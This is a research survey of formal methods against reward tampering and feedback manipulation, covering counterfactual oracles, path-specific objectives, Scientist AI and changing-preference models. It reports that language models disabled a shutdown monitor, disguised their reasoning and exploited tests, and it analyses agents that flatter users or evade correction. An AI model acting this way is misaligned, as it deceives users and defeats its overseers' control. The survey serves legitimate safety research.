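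The guarantees hold only if certain arrows are missing from the causal influence diagram. First, the reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that could show its reward function to others might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the function has to be state-based, meaning that it scores what happens in the world and not which reward function is in force. A function that rewarded the agent for staying uncorrected would violate this condition. Third, the function has to be uninformative about what will happen next in the world. Otherwise an agent might change it to learn something useful from the user's reaction. Agents that ignore later changes to the reward function need only the first two conditions, because they plan as if they will never observe the later functions.

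### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused correction

The agent that accepts correction does so because it plans with false assumptions about its own future. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gets a similar result without them. It defines a goal as corrigible if the goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes that people request through designated channels.

Hudson's construction first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty. An agent that wants to avoid shutdown then has no reason to spend effort preventing a shutdown request. He next shortens the agent's horizon to a single step and sets the reward for each action to the total reward expected under the original goal if the agent refused all requests. The agent receives this amount whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.

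Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target for a reward of 8, but half the time a shutdown request arrives on the way. A detour to a button that blocks the requests reduces the reward by 2.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| straight, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| straight, accept requests | 4 | 8 + δ |
| detour to the button, refuse | 6 | 6 |
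| detour to the button, accept | 6 | 6 + δ |

Under the transformed goal, the agent does best by walking straight to the target and shutting down on request. The agent is myopic, but it doesn't act short-sightedly because its reward includes a prediction of long-run value. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and loses no performance as long as nobody sends a request. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that alters the evaluation can't affect the reward for that action.

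In a gridworld test based on this example, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by the standard methods almost never did. In a second test, about fruit picking, giving a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to do so. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73.4% of runs. Adding the transformed goal to the prompt cut this to 1.0% and cut attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17.3% to 0.1%, but the models still exploited the tests in 92.2% of runs.

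The transformation keeps whatever actions the original goal favoured, which can include tampering with feedback. If the original goal is the total rating over three days, flattering on the first day is still worth 21, while helping is worth at most 19. The transformed assistant would flatter its user and then accept a correction if one came, but a flattered user may see no reason to send one. Hudson also notes that the method does not discourage ways of blocking requests that lose no reward.

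### Feedback as evidence about a hidden goal

An agent built for direct learning has no implemented reward function to protect or alter, at least conceptually. It tries to maximize the intended reward R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* is fixed but unknown, and it uses feedback to work out what Θ* is. By Bayes' rule,

P(Θ* | feedback) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(feedback | Θ*, actions).

The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the person and the machine as players in a game with a shared reward. Only the person knows the reward function, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

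In the gridworld, suppose the agent thinks its designers are equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If it brings in a rock without asking, it expects to earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. If it visits the user first, it can bring in the right object and earn 1. It therefore goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds, whereas an agent that ignores later corrections would never seek one out. To get this behaviour, the programmer must make the agent account for what it would learn in each future it simulates. If the program instead scores every plan by its current best guess, the agent will ignore later changes.

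The same three assumptions apply to the feedback data. Under them, feedback can affect reward only through the agent's own later actions, as the question about flights did, so the agent's only incentive is to make the feedback more informative about Θ*.

The outcome then depends on the likelihood, P(feedback | Θ*, actions), which states how a person with a given goal would respond to a given action. Suppose a user asked a plain question names the right object 90% of the time, but a leading question makes them answer "rocks" 90% of the time whatever they want. If the user answers "rocks" to the leading question, an agent with the correct likelihood still gives rocks a probability of 50%. The agent can foresee that the leading question would teach it nothing, so it asks the plain one. If the designer had assumed that people answer leading questions as accurately as plain ones, the same answer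 would make the agent 90% sure of rocks. This agent would have no reason to avoid leading questions and might ask one because it was quicker, without trying to mislead anyone.

The agent can't correct this error from experience because it never observes the true goal or the intended reward, so the designer has to supply the likelihood. One common choice assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they make better choices more often than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that feedback from a manipulated person may not fit that pattern. A wrong likelihood can also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

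Even with a correct likelihood, the agent has an incentive to extract information. It might interrogate its user forcefully, since answers given under pressure can still be informative.

Other people's feedback is less protected. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) considers two people who want different mixes of two vaccines. Each has an AI assistant that learns from both people's statements and then makes vaccines. One assistant can also poison the other assistant's user, who then gives no feedback. It has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence, but it may benefit from corrupting the other assistant's, because this changes what the other assistant learns and therefore what it produces.

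Ward proposes giving assistants the prior belief that all people want similar things. The other person's statements then carry information about the assistant's own goal, so it may do better to listen. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah objected that this protection is temporary. If silencing the other person is worth 2 points and hearing them is worth 3, the assistant listens, but the value of hearing them falls as the assistant grows more certain of its goal. Once that value is below 2, the assistant does better by poisoning them. Ward agreed that this is a problem and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences as changing over time. He also lists the risk that an assistant would use the other person as an "information pump", which is another case of the interrogation problem.

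The likelihood can be improved somewhat if the person's errors are systematic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator believes the AI did and attributing the feedback to that believed behaviour. In its example of the simulated robot hand that appeared to be grasping a ball, if an evaluator praises the hand and is known to think that it grasped the ball, the praise shows that grasping is good, not that hovering in front of the camera is.

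Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features and add up the value of each feature. Suppose an evaluator watches two videos and believes that both show smooth motion but only the first shows a hand grasping a ball. They score the first video 5 and the second 1, so smoothness must be worth 1 and grasping 4. If the hand never touched the ball in the first video, the true value of that run is 1. Two videos were enough because the evaluator believed that only one showed a grasp. If every video had appeared to show both features, the scores would have determined only the sum of the two values. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity about the value of a run remains.

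Nobody has an exact list of the features a person uses, so the paper proves that a richer model can stand in for the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. It suggests building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but reports no experiments on this. The method corrects only for the evaluator's false beliefs about a run. If the AI has changed what the evaluator values, a perfect model of their beliefs will recover the changed values.

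### The feedback the overseer would have given

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains counterfactual feedback with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence that function. If the instruction instead refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. A third version refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

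The general design replaces "not switched on" with a fixed safe policy, chosen for its small influence on the overseer. The agent scores a plan by the sum of R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ), where Sₜ is the state the plan would actually bring about at time t, and Θ̃ₜ is the reward function that would have resulted at that time if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start. Everitt and colleagues draw this as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. Because the reward function comes from the second copy, the agent's effect on the user's actual opinion can now change the score only through what the agent learns and then does.

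To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the states and feedback that would follow from it, infers from these predictions what the overseer seems to want, and works out what feedback the safe policy would have produced. Suppose the safe policy in the gridworld is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would have favoured diamonds under that policy, so it gathers diamonds without having to meet the user.

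For the rated assistant, the obvious safe policy is to help every day. Under that policy the user would not have changed, so flattering once still scores 17. The two designs behave differently when the user would have changed anyway. If the user is about to start a new job and will need shorter answers, a counterfactual agent can prepare for it, while an agent scoring by today's standard would keep giving long answers until the standard changed.

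Predicting counterfactual feedback is hard, but for some questions an experiment can supply it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. Such an AI could still manipulate readers through its answers. The paper assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would persuade readers to release the oracle, and being released would give it the maximum reward.

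In their design, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it. An automatic system then waits for the outcome F, compares it with the answer o, and gives the oracle a reward such as −(F − o)². The best answer under this rule is the expected value of F. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down before people read the answer. Its answer therefore affects its reward only when that answer has influenced nobody, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading readers to release it.

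One experiment used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors see a prediction, they react to it, and the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted profit.

In one example, a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction. An oracle rewarded for being right in public would look for a self-fulfilling prediction, which here is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle answers 6, and when people read this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on public ones. Removing the oracle's incentive to steer the world therefore makes it worse at forecasting what happens when people use its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also draws this oracle as a twin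 network, and finds that the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies disappears because the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

The method suits only questions that a machine can mark without human help. Someone who asks whether a medical treatment works has to test the treatment even when the answer has been erased, or the oracle learns nothing. People also have to avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and would then predict a world in which people read the second answer. Training is also slow, because an erasure rate of 1% would give the oracle one marked answer per hundred questions.

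### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues offer two tests a designer can use to tell whether a particular way of learning from people is open to manipulation. They illustrate the tests with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. The child adopts whatever goal the first parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because banking is the easier goal.

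Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with. An agent may even give up reward to rig the process. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career, the child still asks her and gets 9, although asking the father would have been better whichever career the child ended up with.

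If each parent is equally likely to say either thing, independently of the other, asking the mother and asking the father both lead to banking half the time. The process is now unriggable. Yet in any world where the parents disagree, the child's choice still settles the matter. An uninfluenceable process rules this out by making the right reward function a fact about the environment μ, so that the history of events h serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

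P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The child's process passes this test if both parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then only reveals which kind of world it is.

An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to manipulate its reward, as an example from chess shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets the point when its opponent wins. The chance that its reward function favours white is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

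Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents on a gridworld version of the career example, in which each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's safe policy was to go to the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as the correct one.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Reward by its own estimate | True reward | True reward of the counterfactual agent |
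|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, then take the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| either answer equally likely from each | ask the father, who is nearer, and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The middle row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on corrections. The standard agent's world model already implied that either parent would say "doctor", but its reward function remained an even mixture of the two careers as long as it didn't ask. Half of 10 is more than 1, so the agent in effect protected its reward by avoiding a question whose answer it could already predict.

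The experiment also shows that the correct career depends on the safe policy. In the first row, if the safe policy had been to go to the father, medicine would have been the correct career, and the counterfactual agent would have pursued it just as efficiently. Under this formalism, the designer determines whose answer counts by choosing the safe policy, and the agent cannot influence it.

Estimating the counterfactual is also difficult. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to do it if the mechanisms behind the user's corrections work the same way in the actual world and under the safe policy. This approach avoids specifying a likelihood for every kind of tampered feedback, but it can require a lot of computation. The assumption of stable mechanisms is easier to accept for a user who flips two parameters in a gridworld than for a person whose opinions depend on a long history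 of conversations.

A counterfactual agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose a user notices a fault only because they watched the agent at work. If the agent had followed a safe policy of standing still, the user would not have noticed the fault or sent the correction, so the correction doesn't count. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to decide a great deal in advance.

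Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses an uninfluenceable learning process but plans as if nobody will replace it. The agent then has no reason to prevent a replacement, and if the learning goes wrong, its overseers can replace the process with one that outputs whatever reward function is currently installed.

### Whether the remedies work when the user changes

Kasirzadeh and Evans deny that most of these remedies carry over to user tampering. Their objection concerns the requirement that the feedback or the reward function be uninformative about what the world will do next. The designs differ in whether they need it:

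| Design | Incentive that remains | Must the feedback be uninformative? |
|---|---|---|
| today's reward function, later changes foreseen | preserve the function | yes |
| today's reward function, later changes ignored | none | no |
| direct learning | make feedback more informative about the hidden goal | yes |
| counterfactual feedback | make feedback more informative about its counterfactual version | yes |

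Media recommendation violates this requirement because the state contains a record of the user's clicks, which depend on their preferences. Leaving such records out would satisfy the requirement, but then the algorithm could not connect its recommendations with their effects and would have nothing to learn from.

A failed assumption cancels a guarantee but doesn't prove that the incentive exists. Here, though, recommendations can clearly change preferences and, through them, clicks, and this path bypasses what the remedies protect. Suppose a reader clicks on three of every ten political articles, but on six of every ten after a week of provocative ones, and each click is always worth 1 point. Scoring the future by today's reward function, read literally, still gives the provocative plan 6 points per ten articles, and so does a counterfactual reward function that also gives 1 point per click.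 Direct learning might aim at something deeper than clicks, such as what the reader wants, but it assumes that this is fixed, and the recommendations can change it.

Rescoring the rated assistant worked because it treated the user's generosity as part of the reward function. If the reward function had been "the number on the form", today's version of it would have counted the later 8s in full.

*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. If the model predicts three clicks on ten political articles, the reward is the same whether or not a week of provocation came first, so the provocation adds no reward. The recommender still has a reason to recommend things the user would originally have liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as a version of the design that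 ignores later changes, and as the only remedy that might transfer.

It works only if the predictions leave out the effects of influence. A model trained on ordinary browsing histories may have learned that readers click more on politics after a provocative week. If so, it will predict six clicks and the incentive returns. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises the same difficulty in causal terms. If designers fit the model to past click data, as is common, a change in how people react to recommended content would also change the model's predictions. Whether the incentive disappears therefore depends on how the designers built the predictor, which a simple diagram may not show.

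Kasirzadeh and Evans also ask how such a model could keep up with a person's changing interests. Without updates, it would poorly serve a reader who became interested in politics on their own, because they would keep getting the old mix of articles. Updating the model from the reader's recent clicks would solve this, but the recommender has influenced those clicks. An agent that plans beyond the next update would then have an incentive to change the reader before it happens, unless the agent planned as if the update would never happen.

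## Formal analysis: planning with the overseer held fixed or left out of the model

A recommender rewarded according to a fixed model of its user's original tastes gains nothing by changing those tastes. It may still be able to predict how a week of provocative articles would affect the user, because the fixed model affects only how it scores plans. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this approach to any part of the world that designers don't want an agent to use as a means to an end. Other proposals score the agent by its own beliefs, leave people out of its world model, or use the world model only to answer questions.

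### Counting only some of an action's effects

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs meet both conditions. There may be no ethical ranking of beliefs from best to worst, and building a ranking into a machine may itself be unethical. A reward function's code can be delicate for another reason, because an agent that rewrites the code can also remove the penalty for rewriting it.

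A standard agent chooses actions by their total effect on reward. A path-specific objective counts only the effect that travels along chosen paths in the causal influence diagram. The designers pick a default action ā, and the agent scores each action a by

E[ U | action a, later policy π, Z as it would have been after ā ].

Here U is the total reward, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. The delicate state can still affect the reward, but the calculation treats it as if the agent had taken the default action. No path runs from the action to Z in this modified model, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

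Suppose a recommender chooses a mix of articles for a reader's first week and earns 1 point per click over two weeks. The reader's loyalty is the number of articles they open in the second week, and their taste is the share of those articles they click on. The designers are happy for the recommender to earn the reader's loyalty, but they treat taste as delicate. The default choice is the popular mix.

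| First week's mix | Clicks in week 1 | Articles opened in week 2 | Share clicked | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 4 | 10 | 40% | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| careful | 3 | 15 | 40% | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| provocative | 3 | 10 | 80% | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

A standard agent picks the provocative mix, and an agent with a one-week horizon picks the popular one. The path-specific agent picks the careful mix because it will give up a click now to earn loyalty later, but gets no credit for the change in taste.

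Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that most remedies for reward tampering fail in recommender systems because a user's preferences affect what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method allows the delicate state, here the user's preferences, to influence later clicks, but it computes the score from the clicks that a reader with unaltered tastes would have made. They treat several earlier designs, including current-reward-function optimization and counterfactual feedback, as special cases.

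Those clicks are hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because one variable can lie on both a path that counts and one that doesn't. For example, loyalty leads to more clicks, but a loyal reader also sees more articles, which change their taste. Designers therefore need a simulator or an approximation. They can simulate a default policy they trust, write down a rule for how tastes usually develop (an estimate of natural preference shifts), or freeze tastes at their current value.

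To show what the objective does and doesn't discourage, Farquhar and colleagues use an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent does this and earns 10. If the score is calculated as though the person stays on the path, the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. When the researchers made this agent take a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Its average score was 1.43 points.

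The agent responds to changes in the delicate state but doesn't set out to cause them, so it also has no reason to pull the person out of the river. Similarly, an assistant that had accidentally misled its user would gain nothing from the effect that correcting the mistake would have on the user's beliefs.

The designers also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In the table, a reader who opened 15 articles out of compulsion would look the same as a loyal reader, so the objective would reward the recommender for making readers compulsive.

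### Scoring what the agent believes

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) responds to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. An agent whose reward is computed from its observations can gain by forging them, so Hibbard computes the reward from the agent's learned model of its environment instead. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

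In his worked example, the agent earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses a hidden variable r, which always equals the value a visible variable s had one step earlier. New values of s follow a fixed rule 99% of the time. The agent can also replace its observations with anything it likes.

An agent that keeps watching s always knows r and scores 1 at every step. If it invents its observations instead, it can extrapolate from the rule for a while, but its chance of guessing correctly falls to 99% on the second step, about 98% by the fourth and eventually nearly 50%. The agent therefore does not invent its observations.

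Hibbard demonstrates this with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rule would gain nothing by continuing to watch. Another problem is that the designer must describe what they want before the agent has learned its model. If the reward is 1 when "John Smith is healthy", the learned model has to contain something that matches John Smith and his health.

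*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that some utility functions directly favor self-delusion. If utility is the reward the agent observes, the agent does best when a delusion fixes that reward at its maximum. The paper contrasts this with utility functions that depend only on an "inner state" and not on any delusion. According to a footnote, Hibbard argues that his own functions differ in spirit from these delusion-independent ones.

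Everitt and colleagues set out more general conditions. They write the reward as R(Bₜ; Θ), where Bₜ is the agent's belief state, a summary of what it has seen and done so far. The reward function must interpret this summary correctly. Suppose the belief state has two numbers, and the first is the probability that a diamond is in the goal area. An agent that is 90% sure the diamond is there has the belief state (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that uses the first number will treat the probability as 10%.

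The agent must also have no reason to alter its predictive model. Everitt and colleagues find that changes to the model raise the same problem as changes to the reward function. An agent that foresees changes to its model may resist further training, while one that plans as if the model won't change has no reason to interfere with training, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent's observations must still sometimes show whether it is making progress on the task, or its beliefs won't track that progress.

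The gridworld with fake diamonds meets these conditions. The agent starts with a clear view and can later restore it by adding a fifth fake. A model trained to predict future observations therefore predicts better if it tracks the real diamonds, and the reward can depend on them.

With a human overseer, belief-based rewards protect against forged evidence but not against a real change of mind. Suppose the rated assistant earns whatever rating it believes its user would give. Flattery on the first day makes the user more generous, so the assistant's belief is accurate and the three-day plan is still worth 21. To prevent this, designers would also need a method that holds the user's original standard fixed.

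### Leaving people out of the model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that researchers put more effort into systems that do not model people, mainly because such systems are easier to audit. They imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first try it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible. How strong this evidence is for the real design depends on whether the AI knows about transport or about what impresses inspectors.

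Suppose half of all proposals are good, and good ones always pass inspection. If the system knows only about transport, perhaps one bad proposal in ten passes by chance. A proposal that passes is then good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If the system has learned what inspectors like, and eight bad proposals in ten pass, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so a high score is weaker evidence of knowledge.

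Removing the human model doesn't make the audit fully independent. If engineers keep debugging a system until its output passes the audit, they may end up selecting designs that fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when engineers revise the system. A system that models people, by contrast, can look for a convincing proposal every time it plans.

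They also argue that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A programming error could turn a system that accurately predicts people's reactions into one that exploits those reactions. The same error would be less dangerous in a system that knew little about people.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah about this proposal. In Shah's summary, the main counterargument is that avoiding human models also rules out human oversight of how an agent thinks, because an agent under such oversight would probably learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. That oversight could make the agent much safer.

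### Predictors that do not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that may model people in detail but does not choose actions. One component generates causal theories to explain its data. Another estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over the theories, with more weight on those that are simple and fit the data well. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the system's actions to giving probabilities.

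This scheme does not use an overseer's approval as reward. Training adjusts the system's parameters towards a fixed mathematical target based on static data, so changing someone's mind cannot improve the training score. The system also treats what people write as evidence. The data establish that someone wrote X, and the truth of X is only one possible explanation of why they wrote it. If a flattered user praised the system, it would treat the praise as another fact to explain.

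A prediction can still change what it predicts. Suppose a bank's depositors read the system's forecasts. If the system forecasts a 90% chance that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails in 90% of such cases. If it forecasts a 5% chance, they leave their money where it is, and the bank fails in 5% of such cases. Either forecast would be accurate once depositors had read it, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with a hidden goal could choose the forecast that serves that goal.

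Their remedy resembles the oracle whose answers were sometimes erased by a random event. The user asks how likely the bank is to fail if the system's answer has no influence on the world. If the bank would fail 5% of the time without any forecast, 5% is the only correct answer. This answer remains accurate after publication, unlike the one about the fictional companies, which became inaccurate because investors reacted to it.

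The question must also describe a situation to which the system assigns a nonzero probability. Otherwise the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system estimate what would happen if people saw the first copy's answer. The developers could then withhold a harmful answer without changing how the first copy predicts.

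*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that a disinterested predictor can forecast the behaviour of agents without being an agent itself. The argument relies on "consequence-invariant" training, in which a prediction's effects on the world do not influence how the system is adjusted. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but it doesn't select answers to bring those effects about. LawZero, the research organization behind the paper, says the argument rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The argument covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

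Such agents bring back the original problem. Suppose a simple program uses an honest predictor to get the expected total rating of each of the eight plans in the three-day example. The predictor correctly gives 21 for flattering once and then helping. If the program carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating, it is a planner with an excellent world model, and it will flatter the user.

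Bengio and colleagues recognize that outside software could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do. They propose using the predictor as a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. This works best for harms that people can describe in advance. For a gradual change in someone's opinions, designers would have to decide which changes count as harm, a decision that path-specific objectives were meant to spare them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio now believes developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

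### Influence without an incentive

An agent can change people even if it gains nothing by doing so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability: actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but doesn't break when used as a mallet.

Their own recommender simulation is not stable. It contains ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Training periodically replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Scoring the recommenders with path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they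 already like.

Something similar could happen on a real platform if the articles that most interest a user also happen to radicalize them. Suppose the careful mix in the two-week example also changed the reader's taste. Its path-specific score would still be 9, and the agent would still choose it, because the objective removes the reward for changing the reader without penalizing the change.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code of a reward function. They suggest that it may also hold for political preferences, since people already face influences from many directions. They offer no data for this, and an assistant that talks to the same person every day could be an unusually steady influence. They acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove, although a single example can show that a system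 is unstable.

### Whether a useful system can avoid modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their proposal may be hard to apply. A transit system is for people, for example, so it is hard even to specify the task of designing one without describing them. Explicit specifications also tend to leave out things people care about, which is one reason designers turned to learning from human feedback. A system that models people may also perform better. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive. They conclude that designers should model people either very well or not at all, and should probably decide which early on.

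The other proposals allow the system to know about people. A path-specific agent may need an especially good model of its user, since it has to estimate how their tastes would have developed after an action it didn't take. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The comparison makes it plausible that knowledge and goals can be separate, but it doesn't show that a particular training method separates them. Any outside program that uses the predictor to plan can also draw on its detailed knowledge of people, so Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about errors still applies.

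An AI system may learn to model people from its training data even if its designers try to prevent it. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Text and video made by people contain far more, so a language model is a poor starting point for their approach. They suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds, which they think would make human models much less likely to develop.

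Scientist AI would learn from human writing, which describes many people with goals and plans, so one of its theories might contain a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues answer that the extra instructions make a theory longer, and each additional bit halves its prior probability, so ten bits would make it 1,024 times less probable before the system considers the data. Planning towards the goal would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. The penalty for length belongs to an ideal calculation that a trained neural network only approximates, and they say that understanding the threat of hidden goals will take more research.

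## Formal analysis: whose judgement counts when preferences change

Current-reward-function optimization, counterfactual feedback and path-specific objectives each shield some version of a person's preferences from the agent's influence. The designer still has to choose which version, and people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant has to disobey either her earlier request or her later one.

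The case gets harder if developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's later satisfaction. It may have learned to soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly. She would then be sincerely satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

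M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the usual sets of states and actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so one action can change both.

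An ordinary Markov decision process can also include the user's mental state, but it assigns only one reward to each step. In a DR-MDP, every possible self can rate every step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a person who is sober now can rate what a friend should do when that person is drunk. The designer then has to decide which self's rating the agent should use.

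R_θ is whatever a good reward-learning method would infer from the person at that moment, so it reflects hunger, biases and false beliefs as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a person's reward function has changed when they decline breakfast because they have just eaten. But they doubt that any method will recover one true reward function beneath the changing ones, because that would require either an accurate model of human bias or a person who gives unbiased answers.

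A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes

EU_θ(π) = E_π[ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where a single self rates the whole run. If no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, the process is normatively ambiguous.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy π₀, under which the system does nothing at every step. They call the probabilities of the person's successive cognitive states under π₀ the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

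Unlike the definition of an instrumental control incentive, this one also covers side effects that don't benefit the system. Carroll and colleagues include them partly because Farquhar and colleagues found that preferences drifted in their recommender simulation.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. His two selves rate the actions differently:

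| Who rates | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would always want to see it, even if he later stopped being one. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

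A recommender that learns from clicks scores each reaction by the preferences Bob has at the time. The original Bob rates the first exposure at −100, and the conspiracy theorist he becomes rates each later one at +100. Over H steps, constant influence totals −100 + 100(H − 1) and constant inaction totals 10H. Inaction scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence scores higher over three, by 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 points with every further step.

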